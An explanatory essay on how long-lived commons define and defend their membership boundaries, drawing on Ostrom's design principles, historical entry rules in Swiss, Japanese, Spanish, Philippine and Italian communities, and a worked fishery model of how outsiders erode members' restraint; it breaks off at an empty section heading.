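# Boundaries and the Exclusion of Outsiders in Self-Governed Commons

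## What a commons is and what its boundaries do

A commons is a resource that many people use, such as a pasture, fishery, forest or irrigation canal, together with the group that governs it and the rules the group keeps. Some commons have lasted for centuries without a private owner or government agency running them. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career comparing commons that endured with commons that collapsed. A boundary was the first item on her list of features that the enduring ones shared. Their users knew where the resource ended and who had a right to it, and they could keep other people out.

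This differs from everyday speech, in which a commons belongs to everybody. The confusion arises partly because people use the word for both a kind of resource and a way of governing it, and much of the early theory did not distinguish between them.

### The resource and the rules

*An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), defines a common-pool resource as one large enough that keeping people away from it is costly, though not impossible, and in which whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. For example, a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to another. Ostrom's examples include groundwater basins and grazing land, but also bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose users compete for processing time.

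A commons has a stock, which users share, and a flow, which they divide among themselves. A fishing ground is a stock, and the tons of fish that boats land each year are a flow. A renewable resource lasts if users on average take no more than the stock replaces. Because the stock is shared, work done to maintain it also benefits people who didn't help. When some farmers clear a silted canal, the water runs better for every farmer along it, including those who stayed at home, so there is always a temptation to let others do the work.

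Public goods also tempt people to benefit without paying, since something like a weather forecast is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. But another listener doesn't reduce what is left for others, as another fishing boat does. Private goods such as bread are used up, but a locked cupboard is enough to protect them. Users of a common-pool resource have a strong reason to keep outsiders away and no easy way to do it.

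A forest is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, complained that economists used "common-property resource" for property owned by a government, property owned and defended by a community, and property owned by no one. The better term for the last of these is open access, which means that nobody has the right to keep anyone from using the resource.

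### Hardin's pasture

The most famous argument about shared resources, ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), depends on that confusion. It describes a pasture "open to all", where each herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen would share the damage from overgrazing. So he adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman does the same until the pasture is ruined.

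Suppose *n* herdsmen share a pasture equally, and an extra cow brings its owner a gain of *b* but does *c* worth of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only *c/n* of the damage, so he gains by adding the cow whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, while the group loses whenever *c* is greater than *b*. With ten herdsmen, a cow that earns its owner 1 and does 3 worth of damage leaves him 0.7 ahead and the group as a whole 2 behind. As *n* grows, the owner's share of the damage shrinks towards zero, and on a pasture open to all, nothing limits *n*.

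Hardin's herdsmen hold no meetings, set no limits on their herds and cannot turn newcomers away. His pasture is open access, and his argument holds for open access if users are self-interested and demand for grass is high enough. It does not carry over to a pasture whose users have rules. Hardin came to accept much of this. His later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Tragedy of the Commons*, described old English pastures that escaped ruin through "stinting", a tradition that limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. In an essay on the Garrett Hardin Society's website, he conceded that, judging by his critics, his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

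For commons from which people take things, as herdsmen take grass, Hardin proposed private property or something like it, which is a form of exclusion. He suggested selling crowded national parks or rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. Because nobody can readily fence air or water, his remedy for pollution was coercive laws, or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He and Ostrom agreed that unlimited entry was dangerous but differed over who could stop it. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom read Hardin as holding that the herdsmen were trapped and that a solution had to come from outside. Theory seemed to support him, because rules are themselves a public good for the people who live under them. Everyone gains from a working quota, including those who skipped the meetings, so a purely self-interested herdsman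 would leave the drafting and policing to others. Fieldwork showed that some groups nevertheless write rules, watch one another and punish offenders at their own expense, while others never manage to do so.

### Eight principles and the first of them

Ostrom and her colleagues collected and coded case studies of both sorts, and she hoped to find the particular rules that went with success. She could not. In one place rights to water came with a parcel of land, in another grazing rights passed from father to son, and both arrangements had lasted. So she looked for regularities at a more general level and called them design principles. Ostrom listed eight in 1990, the last of them only for resources that form part of a larger system:

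1. It is clear who may take from the resource, and clear where the resource ends.
2. Limits on taking suit local conditions and match what members must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are members themselves or answer to the members.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and usually start small.
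6. Members and their officials have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the members' right to make their own rules.
8. Small units of government sit within larger ones, each with its own share of the work.

She had chosen her cases because they had survived, and she called the principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary. Later case studies mostly supported the principles as a set, which is weaker evidence than showing that a commons fails without a particular one.

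Ostrom wrote in her first principle that the people or households with rights to withdraw from the resource "must be clearly defined, as must the boundaries of the CPR itself", where CPR stands for common-pool resource. Other scholars later urged her to split this into two principles, and by 2009 she was inclined to agree. The user boundary separates members from outsiders, so a member knows whose restraint she can count on and who owes a day's work on the canal. The resource boundary marks the limits of what the group governs, and therefore where she may cut or graze.

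The boundary around the users or the boundary around the resource can be clear while the other is vague. A village may know all its herders by name but have only a rough idea of where its range ends and the neighbours' begins. The users of a groundwater basin may be easy to list because they own the wells, but finding the basin's edges can take geologists years of expensive work.

Ostrom's reason for the principle was that members will not have even a minimal interest in coordinating unless some set of users can exclude others. Suppose the members of a fishing village agree to land fewer fish so that the stock can recover. If anyone may fish there, boats from elsewhere can take the fish the villagers left. The villagers would then gain less from their restraint than they expected, and at worst the newcomers would destroy the stock.

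The threat of outsiders entering also raises members' discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future gains relative to present ones. Ostrom argued that this rate could approach 100 per cent where demand is high and many outsiders are ready to enter, because somebody else will probably catch any fish a member leaves for next year. Members then take what they can now, much as they would if they were never going to meet again.

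Ostrom also insisted that closing the boundary is not enough. A small, closed group with good boats can still deplete a fishery, so her list includes seven more principles.

As worded, the principle requires only that the boundary be clear, but the argument for it depends on somebody being able to turn people away. Morrow and Hull, whose criticisms Ostrom discussed in her chapter in Ingram and Hong, wanted the principle itself to include users' ability to defend the resource effectively from outsiders. Ostrom thought this an improvement. How much the difference matters depends on what outsiders are being kept from.

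### Five rights and five positions

People often speak of access to a commons as if one either had it or did not. Schlager and Ostrom broke it up into five separate rights:

- Access is the right to enter the resource.
- Withdrawal is the right to take products from it, such as fish, water or timber.
- Management is the right to regulate how members use the resource and to improve it.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who may enter, and whether and how that permission can pass to someone else.
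- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. (Ostrom's later wording covers the sale or lease of any of the other four.)

The first two are rights to do something in the forest or on the water. The other three give the holder a say over what people may do there in future, a difference Schlager and Ostrom thought crucial.

In practice, people tend to accumulate these rights in the order given, and each stage has a name. The 1992 article listed four positions, and Ostrom later added a fifth, the authorised viewer, who may enter but take nothing. A day visitor to a jointly held forest who acquired the rights one by one would pass through all five.

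| Position | Right she gains | What she can now do in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised viewer | Access | Walk and picnic on a day permit, but not pick a mushroom |
| Authorised user | Withdrawal | Gather mushrooms or cut firewood, within limits that others set |
| Claimant | Management | Help to set those limits, and to fence or replant the forest |
| Proprietor | Exclusion | Help to decide whether a newcomer may enter, and on what terms |
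| Owner | Alienation | Sell or lease her rights, including her say in running the forest |

In many long-lived commons the members are proprietors, who can keep others out but cannot sell their place. The field studies give little support to the view, which many economists had held, that the right to sell is decisive because people look after what they can sell. Schlager's comparison of inshore fisheries, which Ostrom summarised in Ingram and Hong, found that even claimants could organise themselves. The right to exclude made fishers better able to protect their grounds and more willing to invest in regulating them, while the right to sell mattered less than the literature had claimed.

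Some groups organise without any right to exclude, but their position can be precarious. Schlager and Ostrom describe fishers in the estuary at Valença, Brazil, who quarrelled over tangled gear and the best spots until they divided the water by type of equipment and drew lots for turns. This worked for decades because nobody else wanted to fish there. Then the government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, but wealthier people nearby did, and they sent in hired crews who had never fished before. Men shot at one another and wrecked equipment, the old arrangements broke down, and the fishers overharvested the estuary and eventually abandoned it. The newcomers brought new technology as well as greater numbers, so this one case cannot show that open entry alone did the damage. It does fit Schlager and Ostrom's suggestion that claimants do well mainly where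 isolation or lack of interest keeps others away.

### Clear boundaries and closed ones

Fisheries in Maine and Alaska, as Schlager and Ostrom described them in 1992, show that a boundary can be clear without being closed. Maine gave the legal right to catch lobster to everyone who obtained a licence. The licence made it clear who had that right, and anyone who met the terms could get one. Lobstermen in many harbours ran a stricter system of their own, without the law's backing. Alaska also required permits for salmon and herring, but a commission fixed the number in each fishery, so a newcomer generally had to buy one from somebody who was leaving. That boundary was both clear and closed, but the state had closed it. The fishers could sell their permits but had no direct vote on how many there should be.

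A clear boundary can also move. Many herding peoples have a home range, a wider area for normal seasons, and a further one that they may use when the rains fail at home. A neighbouring group may graze the same land at certain times of year, after the group whose home it is. The herders know whose turn comes first, even if the arrangement looks vague to an outsider. Conversely, the boundaries of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve are precise on official maps but unknown to many people who farm there. When a researcher surveyed a farming community in one of the reserve's buffer zones, almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries, as Ostrom reported in Ingram and Hong.

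Exclusion also comes in degrees, because a group can refuse one right and grant another. A visitor with a day permit may be allowed to enter a forest but not to harvest from it. Fishing crews who camp for the season on Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, decide among themselves where each may set its net, and no crew may place one directly in front of or behind another's. But they have no say over who else comes to fish. A village might let strangers gather firewood for years without giving them a vote on the rules. Saying that a commons "excludes outsiders" is therefore not very informative without specifying which right they lack and who decided it.

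Do durable commons need exclusion, and if so, from which rights? Ostrom's argument suggests that they do, but the claimants who organised without exclusion suggest that the need may not be universal. A similar question arises about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and communicating. If they ran their own institutions to govern something they shared, would those institutions also rely on excluding humans or other AI systems?

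## How people become members of long-lived commons

The communities from which Ostrom drew her first principle all knew who their members were, but their rules for gaining, keeping and losing membership differed widely. Newcomers often needed more than money to join.

### Citizens and cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately. They jointly own the high summer pastures (the "alp"), the forests, the stony waste land, the irrigation channels, and the paths and roads between them. Robert Netting, an American anthropologist whose work Ostrom relied on, first came in 1970 and spent about a year and a half there in all, according to Swissinfo.

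On 1 February 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles that set up an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. Under these articles, a stranger who bought land there gained no right to graze cows on the alp in summer, use the common land or fell timber. The people who already held land and water rights kept the power to decide whether to admit him.

A regulation of 1517 barred citizens themselves from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from private meadows, so a man with hay for three cows could graze three on the common pasture, however many he could afford to buy in spring. A man needed citizenship to graze the alp at all, and a citizen without land could graze very little there. The rule was easy to enforce because somebody had to count the cows on arrival anyway to work out each family's share of the cheese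 at the end of the summer. Netting found the villagers still enforcing it more than four centuries later.

Membership passed down through families, though Ostrom gives two accounts of this that do not quite agree. She writes that all legitimate children shared equally in their parents' private land and consequently in access to the commons. Elsewhere she writes that in the Swiss mountains individual men inherited the right, provided that they owned property in the village and remained citizens. Equal inheritance would have multiplied the claimants if every child had stayed and married. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration kept the population down, so the entry rule was not the only limit on membership.

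Netting warned against treating Törbel as the model for every Swiss village. Some villages allotted grazing by the amount of meadow a farmer owned or the value of his land in the valley, and a few let every citizen graze the same number of animals. Collective ownership is widespread. Head-König, in *Common land and collective property in pre-Alpine and Alpine Switzerland*, reports that it covered 94 per cent of the area of canton Uri in the 1960s and 1970s. Haller and colleagues describe corporations of citizens that have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

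### Households in Japanese villages

Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka are three villages north of Mount Fuji whose common forests and grasslands supplied timber, thatch, fodder, firewood and fertiliser. The American political scientist Margaret McKean studied their written rules and interviewed people who remembered the commons of the 1920s. In *Making the Commons Work*, she also traces how villages gained control of such land. Medieval landholders had appointed leading peasants as their agents, and villagers needed these agents' permission to enter the uncultivated land. As public order broke down between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries, villagers increasingly governed the land themselves, and by 1600 most villages owned large expanses of it. People had used uncultivated land communally for centuries before anybody limited that use. *The Medieval Origins of Common Land in Japan* dates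 the first village regulation in central Japan to the fourteenth century, when a growing population and spreading fields were making such land scarce.

The members of a Japanese commons were households. Each village recorded a definite number of them, and a household could not divide in two without the village's permission. A younger son who married had no separate claim to the commons unless the village let him start his own household. Large households were at a considerable disadvantage because a family of ten had the same right as a family of four.

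One village's way of sharing winter fodder shows why existing members cared how many households belonged. On the appointed day each household sent one adult, who waited for the temple bell and then cut grass in line with the others. After the grass had dried, the villagers tied it into equal bundles, divided the bundles into one pile per household, and drew lots for the piles. Any additional household would have made every pile smaller. Each household also owed labour, for example at the annual burning, when villagers cut firebreaks and then watched the flames. They recorded who turned up, and excused absences only for illness, family tragedy or a lack of able-bodied adults.

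Living in a village did not always make a family a member. Depending on the village, families gained political rights by having rights to cultivate land, paying taxes or owning land. In some villages almost every household had political rights and could use the commons, while in others a smaller group held them. Members who broke the rules could be banished, which was the gravest penalty.

A household could belong to several commons at once. The villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka each shared land with one or both of the others, and all three used the north slope of Mount Fuji along with eight more villages. A family from Nagaike could gather on that slope but had no right to enter land that belonged to Yamanaka alone.

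McKean estimated that Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares in common during the Tokugawa period (1600–1867), and she had found no commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Japan was unusual, however, in closing its ports to trade for two centuries and in having almost no population growth between 1721 and 1846. Village assemblies therefore faced less pressure to admit new households than they might have elsewhere. McKean cautioned that Japan's isolation could limit the lessons for poorer countries today.

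Villages later found new uses for their commons without giving up control of membership. Some divided the land into plots for individual co-owners, who could not sell them. These villages redrew lots for the plots every two or three years so that nobody would treat one as private property. Nagaike eventually sold part of its land to a developer, who built holiday flats with a view of Mount Fuji.

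### Water with land and water without it

Eighty-four farmers served by two canals near Valencia, in eastern Spain, met at a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve written regulations on who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, and who owed what towards maintenance. Many of the customs were older. Ostrom estimates that farmers there have been meeting to revise their rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000.

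In Valencia the right to water is attached to the land. Fields that farmers were already irrigating before the Christian reconquest of 1238 count as irrigated land, each entitled to water in proportion to its size. The remaining land counts as dry, although some of it may receive water when there is plenty. Anyone who inherits, buys or leases an irrigated field gets the water with it. An outsider can therefore buy a field and receive water without a vote of the neighbours, whereas the people of Törbel could refuse him. Once he owns a field he can also help to elect the syndic, the canal's chief officer, who must himself own and farm land that the canal serves.

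This rule limits the irrigated area but not the number of farmers. Farms around Valencia have become very fragmented, and more than 80 per cent of them are smaller than one hectare. If four heirs divide a field, the canal serves four farmers instead of one, which complicates irrigation turns and elections but does not increase the irrigated area.

Alicante, farther south, has even less water and a different rule. There too the rights were originally attached to land, but soon after the reconquest farmers began to trade them separately. A right entitles its holder to the canal's flow for a fixed length of time. In 1594 the farmers took the initiative in building the Tibi Dam, which doubled the usable supply. The owners of irrigable land who had paid for the dam received the rights to this "new water". People who already held rights kept the "old water", but from then on they could sell or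 rent it only to owners of land eligible for new water, so people without such land could no longer buy rights.

In Alicante, irrigation water is actively traded, but only landowners within the irrigated area can buy it. Before each round of irrigation, right-holders collect slips of paper, each good for between twenty seconds and an hour of water. Farmers who need more buy slips at an informal market on Sunday mornings, at the auction that follows, or on ordinary market days.

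A farmer in Alicante needs 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' general assembly and 3.6 to serve on its executive commission, but 63 per cent of the farms have less than one hectare. The owner of a single small farm can irrigate, so he has two of Schlager and Ostrom's five rights, access and withdrawal, but he has little part in management.

In a comparison that Ostrom reports, Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson judged that Alicante's system let farmers make the most efficient use of everything other than water, and that Valencia's was the least efficient of the Spanish systems. They left out the cost of the water and of running the canals. Both systems survived, so a commons can evidently last with tradable shares if its members control who may buy them. Alicante's farmers have governed themselves less continuously than Valencia's, though. The crown took the dam in 1739 and kept it for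 a century, farmers waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers, and the Spanish Civil War interrupted that right until 1950.

### Shares earned by labour

Tenant farmers in Ilocos Norte, a province in the northern Philippines, acquired land without money by jointly offering to irrigate a landowner's dry fields in exchange for the right to farm part of them. The landowner kept the title, and the farmers kept their plots as long as they maintained the canals. These irrigation associations are called zanjeras. Farmers who already owned land founded others to water their own fields. Zanjeras may combine local and Spanish traditions. Spanish priests mentioned them in 1630, and the province had 686 communal irrigation systems in 1979.

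When tenants establish a zanjera, each receives one share, called an *atar*, and the total number of shares is fixed at that point. A share carries one vote, a proportionate part of the land, and a duty to provide labour and building materials. The founders divide the land into three or more sections and give each member a plot in every section. Everybody then farms some land near the head of the canal, where water arrives first, and some near the tail. In a dry year the members can leave the lowest section unwatered, and they all lose a similar amount.

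Nine zanjeras jointly maintain a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock across the Bacarra-Vintar river. The river destroys the dam every rainy season, sometimes three or four times a season. Robert Siy, whose study Ostrom used, calculated that a full share required an average of 53 days of labour in 1980, and as many as 86 in one zanjera. Because some farmers held a share jointly, the average for a working member was about 39 days. Members turned up for roughly 94 per cent of the days they owed.

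Later generations inherit or buy their place. A founder with three sons may leave each of them a third of his plots and a third of the work that comes with them. As shares are divided, it becomes harder to tell who has done his part, so some zanjeras now make one person responsible for each original share. Some also require approval before a member sells his share or brings in a tenant. These zanjeras explain the duties to the newcomer first, and in a few cases he must sign an agreement accepting the by-laws, which usually allow the association to expel him and confiscate his land. Expulsion is a serious threat because many people in the area have no land and compete fiercely for these places.

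### Counting entry rules

Törbel, Valencia and the rest are only a few cases, and all of them survived. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, counted 27 kinds of entry rule in the much larger collection of case studies that she and her colleagues had coded. About half concerned the users themselves, such as where they lived, what organisation they belonged to, or their age, clan or caste. The other half concerned their relationship with the resource, such as owning land or a fishing berth, winning a lottery or using a certain kind of gear.

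Edella Schlager examined 44 groups of inshore fishers, of which 33 had entry rules. None of the 33 relied on a single rule.

| Requirement for fishing | Groups using it, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Living in a nearby community | 30 |
| Using a specified type of gear | About two-thirds |
| Belonging to a local organisation | 13 |
| Having bought an asset, such as a fishing berth | 7 |
| Race | 5 |
| Winning a lottery | 5 |
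| Registration | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3 |
| A government licence | 3 |
| Owning nearby land | 3 |
| Age | 2 |

Nearly all of the 33 fishing groups with entry rules in Schlager's study required members to live locally, while only three required them to hold land. Fishers have little use for a field, but neighbours know one another and will probably meet again next season. Schlager did not find that any particular entry rule was associated with better results. The 33 groups tended to solve their shared problems more effectively than the 11 without entry rules, although groups that can agree on such rules may also be better organised in other ways.

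Membership rules varied less among irrigation systems. Shui Yan Tang studied 43 of them, some run by farmers and others by government agencies, and found that 32 required an irrigator to own land in the area the canals served. Every government system used only that rule. Many of the farmer-run systems added other requirements or used different ones, such as membership of a local organisation, ownership of part of the flow, or a fee for each use.

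Fewer than 40 per cent of the irrigation systems that made land the only requirement for membership earned a good rating for maintenance and for keeping to the rules, against more than 90 per cent of the others. Ostrom blamed the way officials plan canals. To justify the cost of construction and win support, they draw a service area larger than the canals can supply. Everyone with land inside it then has a right to water, but there isn't enough. Deliveries become unpredictable, and farmers stop obeying the rules or cleaning the canals.

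Tang's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the entry rule from the effect of management, because all the government systems used land as the only requirement for entry. The rule does not seem to cause failure by itself, since farmers in Valencia tied water to land for centuries with good results. They tied it to land that people had already been irrigating, and they had other rules for dividing the water when it ran short.

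### Marrying into the commons in the Italian Alps

Most of these accounts describe entry rules at one moment or as if they never changed. Casari and Lisciandra (2016), in *Gender Discrimination in Property Rights*, followed them across six centuries in Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy. Beginning in 1202, villagers there wrote charters for their common pastures and forests, and the ruling Prince-Bishop of Trento confirmed the charters. These resembled Törbel's rules in many ways, and some also limited a family's summer herd to the number of animals its hay could feed through the winter. Napoleon invaded in 1796, and a later government abolished the system in 1807.

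As in Japan, membership belonged to the family under one roof. A family with full membership could live in the village, use the commons, take part in the assembly and pass its right on to its children. Artisans, shopkeepers and servants often had only the right to live there, and some outsiders could use the commons during their lifetime but could not pass that right on to their heirs.

An outsider could buy full membership from the assembly, but not from an individual member. The assembly usually decided by simple majority, though some villages required a unanimous vote. It generally expected the buyer to have a good reputation, to have lived in the village for some time, and to pay a sum into the village treasury.

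The other way for outsiders to gain access was through marriage. Where daughters inherited membership on the same terms as sons, a man from a poor village could marry a woman from a rich one and raise children with full rights there. Suppose a rich village has 100 families, each with a son and a daughter, and all 200 children marry outsiders and stay. The next generation has 200 families and half as much common land per family. If only sons pass on membership, the daughters have reason to move to their husbands' villages, the sons bring in wives, and the number of families stays at 100. This rule still lets members marry outsiders, but it removes an outside man's reason to settle in his wife's village.

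In 1583, the people of the Fiemme valley decided that women who married outsiders would lose their membership rights. Their governor explained to the Prince-Bishop that many outsiders had lately been marrying local women "with the sole purpose of acquiring membership rights". In the village of Fondo, a daughter without brothers could inherit membership until 1777. The assembly then decided that she could use the commons only during her lifetime, and that her heirs would count as foreigners.

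Casari and Lisciandra identified the inheritance rule in force by 1801 in 80 villages. In 75 of them, membership passed only through sons, and in three, a daughter could inherit if she had no brothers. In the other two, on the border with German-speaking territory, a single child inherited, usually a son. No village still treated sons and daughters equally. Excluding sons instead of daughters would have limited membership just as well, but the assemblies that chose the rule were almost entirely male.

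The early evidence is limited. For 1348, the inheritance rule is known in only 25 villages, and even by 1801 most villages with charters had never written one down. Casari and Lisciandra argue that equal inheritance was probably widespread at first and that villagers recorded a rule only after a dispute. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on inference from the absence of written rules.

Casari and Lisciandra's statistics give some support to the idea that villagers were protecting their land. Among 289 villages with charters, those with more valuable common land per person were more likely to have written an inheritance rule by 1801. Villages high above the regional capital, where the land was poorer and fewer outsiders came, were less likely to have written one. A village was also more likely to adopt a rule while the region's population was growing, or once its neighbours had adopted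 theirs. But when Casari and Lisciandra analysed the timing of the rules, the effect of land value per person was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because they had to estimate early populations and land values from much later records. They also had no systematic figures on migration, so the clearest evidence of motive comes from written statements such as the one by the governor of Fiemme.

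The influence of neighbours suggests how closure could spread. When one village shut out men who married in, those men had reason to look to villages that were still open, and members there then had more reason to shut them out too. Lisciandra and Casari's later model, in *Institutional Change in Property Rights*, shows how a change that begins in richer communities can spread until a whole region is locked into inheritance through men. They conclude that only an intervention from above could then restore equal rights.

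### What the entry rules have in common

Almost all these rules tie the use of a resource to a stake in the place that a member cannot easily take elsewhere, such as a field, a family home or a share in a dam he has helped to rebuild year after year. Economists who worry about overuse often recommend cutting the number of users and then selling licences to whoever will pay. Ostrom objected in 1999 that this lets in strangers with no long-term interest in the resource, which lowers trust and makes the rules more expensive to enforce. The water market in Alicante suggests that admitting strangers is more of a problem than requiring payment. Her long-lived cases also had stable populations without great differences in wealth, skill or ethnicity, so their members might have trusted one another even under a looser entry rule.

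The rules also set limits, often on something other than the number of people. Japanese villagers counted households, the founders of zanjeras counted shares, and in Valencia the limit was on irrigated land. Births and inheritance can then add people without adding claims. A tighter limit isn't always better, because a smaller group has fewer people to notice a theft or help pay for a guard.

A good entry rule makes members recognisable. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, observed that clear rules let users identify anyone who has no right to be there and act against them. Villagers in Trentino knew who belonged because they had voted on each buyer, and a farmer in Valencia could point to his field as proof of membership. It is harder to predict how newcomers will behave. Some settlers learn the established rules and cause no trouble, while others quarrel over what the rules mean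 and make them much harder to enforce. Many Trentino assemblies required a period of residence before the vote, which gave members time to see how a newcomer behaved.

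## Why restraint among members can depend on keeping others out

Ostrom argues that entry rules matter because outsiders could otherwise take whatever members leave. A small model of a fishery shows that a few outsiders are enough to wipe out the gain from members' restraint.

### An agreement among three fishers

Let *E* be the total effort fishers put into a fishing ground, where one unit might be a hundred days at sea. Each unit earns 12 − *E* after costs, which include what the fishers could have earned ashore, so every extra unit lowers the return on all the others. Together, the fishers earn *E*(12 − *E*). This total is zero at *E* = 0 and again at *E* = 12, where each unit only covers its costs. It is highest at *E* = 6, where each unit earns 6 and the total is 36.

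Three fishers who decide separately will use more than 6 units in total. If the others use *X* units, a fisher who uses *e* earns *e*(12 − *X* − *e*). By the same halfway reasoning, she earns the most by using (12 − *X*)/2, half of what the others leave. The three settle at 3 units each, because any two of them use 6 together and half of the remaining 6 is 3. Each unit then earns 3, so the 9 units earn 27. If they agreed to use 2 units each, they would earn 36 together, 9 more.

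Now suppose one outsider also fishes there. The members hold their total at 6, and their agreement is binding and visible, so the outsider can count on it. She uses half of the remaining 6, which is 3. That takes the total back to 9, each unit earns 3, and the members earn 18. Without an agreement, all four fishers would have used 2.4 units each, for a total of 9.6. Each unit would have earned 2.4, and the three members would have earned 17.28. So the agreement raises the members' earnings by only 0.72, while the outsider, who gives up nothing, earns 9 instead of 5.76.

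With two outsiders, the members gain nothing from their agreement. They again hold their total at 6, and the outsiders use 2 units each, because the others leave each of them 4 units of room and each takes half. The total is 10, each unit earns 2, and the members earn 12. Without an agreement, all five fishers would also use 2 units each, so the members would still use 6 and earn 12. With three or more outsiders, members acting separately would use less than 6 in total, so holding the total at 6 would no longer be restraint.

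These figures assume that the outsiders trust the agreement. Suppose a single outsider does not see it or does not believe it, and the members jointly keep adjusting their use to hers. Once she uses 3, their best total is 4.5 rather than 6. If she expects them to cut back, she will use more and they will cut back further, until she uses 4 and the members together use 4. The members then earn a total of 16, less than the 17.28 they would have earned without any agreement.

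| Situation | Members' effort | Outsiders' effort | Earnings per unit | Members' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders, no agreement | 9 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| No outsiders, agreement | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| One outsider, no agreement | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 17.28 |
| One outsider, binding and visible agreement | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| One outsider, agreement not believed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Two outsiders, no agreement | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
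| Two outsiders, binding and visible agreement | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Members who already have a working agreement double their earnings, from 18 to 36, if they can shut out a single outsider. They would gain as long as guarding the ground cost them less than 18. Exclusion also raises earnings without any agreement, from 17.28 to 27, so a group that defends its boundary has not necessarily learned to restrain itself.

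### What free entry does to earnings

If anyone may fish, newcomers keep arriving as long as a unit of effort earns anything. Eleven fishers acting separately put in 11 units of effort in total, and each unit earns 1, so together they earn 11. Ninety-nine fishers together earn about 1.4. As the number of fishers grows, total effort approaches 12 and total earnings approach zero, and an agreement among three of the fishers cannot prevent this.

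The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon worked this out well before Hardin wrote about his pasture. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries arose because the sea yields no economic rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of harvesting it. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, credit Gordon with the full analysis of open access and Hardin with making the problem famous.

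A fishery can lose its rent even while boats land a good catch, if they spend as much on catching the fish as the fish are worth. *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics* explains that Gordon's analysis also implied that the largest profit takes less effort than the largest catch. The argument later encouraged governments to create individual tradable quotas, a form of private right to fish.

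The effort model covers only one season, so fish left in the water don't grow or breed. If they did, a member who spared young fish would have to wait for the benefit, and an outsider might catch the fish first. But if the stock recovers quickly enough, the fishers may have no dilemma to solve, according to the theory in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*. The paper's laboratory tests suggest that a favourable ecology isn't sufficient, and that a group also needs enough people willing to follow a costly rule. The effort model has no such people, since its fishers feel no obligation and care about nobody else's earnings.

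The argument also assumes that outsiders are as well equipped as members, pay no more to reach the resource, and notice when members harvest less. Outsiders who live far away or have no use for the resource will not respond to members' restraint. This was the case at the Valença estuary until the new nets arrived.

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that outsiders respond to members' restraint. In *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000) let a group discuss their harvests face to face while people outside the discussion drew on the same resource. When the group cut back, the outsiders adjusted their harvests strategically, and this was one of the problems that threatened the group's cooperation.

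### Meeting again next season

Real fishers usually meet again, which gives them a way to enforce an agreement that isn't binding. Each of the three members can use 2 units for as long as the others do, and go back to 3 for good if anyone uses more. If one member cheats while the others use 2 units each, her best choice is 4 units, which earns her 16 that season instead of 12. After that, everyone uses 3 units and she earns 9 a season instead of 12. She gains 4 once and loses 3 every season from then on, so cheating benefits her only if she values next season's earnings at less than four-sevenths of this season's.

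Restraint then becomes possible among people who care only about their own income, provided they notice cheating and none of them knows which season will be the last. It is still not certain, because if everybody uses 3 units every season, nobody gains by being the first to cut back.

Outsiders weaken this arrangement in several ways. Ostrom expected members to discount the future more steeply when others were waiting to enter, so losses in later seasons would deter them less. Members also gain less from an agreement. With one outsider on the ground, a binding agreement is worth 0.24 a season to each member, and a small expense for watching one another would use that up.

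Cheating is also harder to trace when outsiders have access. If only three boats use a fishing ground, a member whose catch falls has two neighbours to suspect. If strangers fish there too, a cheat can blame them. In the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, members broke their agreements more often when monitoring was imperfect and they could blame outsiders for overuse.

Stable membership helps even when it doesn't reduce the number of users. Suppose a ground never has more than three boats, but three strangers replace the previous crews each year. No crew will be there the next year to benefit from holding back or suffer for cheating, so each boat uses 3 units every season. A fourth boat that comes back every year, however, could join the agreement. Four boats using 1.5 units each would earn 9 apiece, against 5.76 if they acted separately. Members may therefore benefit from admitting an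 outsider who returns reliably and whom they can identify.

The ability to exclude outsiders may also change how members treat one another. In *Negotiation in the Commons*, Carpenter draws on field studies and experiments suggesting that this ability gives users the basis for an in-group, and he models communities that then adopt rules to protect their cooperation. His new experiment supported the main predictions. Members who already trust one another may need a boundary less. *Contracting and the Commons* treats trust and clearly defined property rights as partial substitutes because they serve similar purposes in some cases. However, trust among members does not stop outsiders from taking what the members leave.

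### A simulation of a hundred villages

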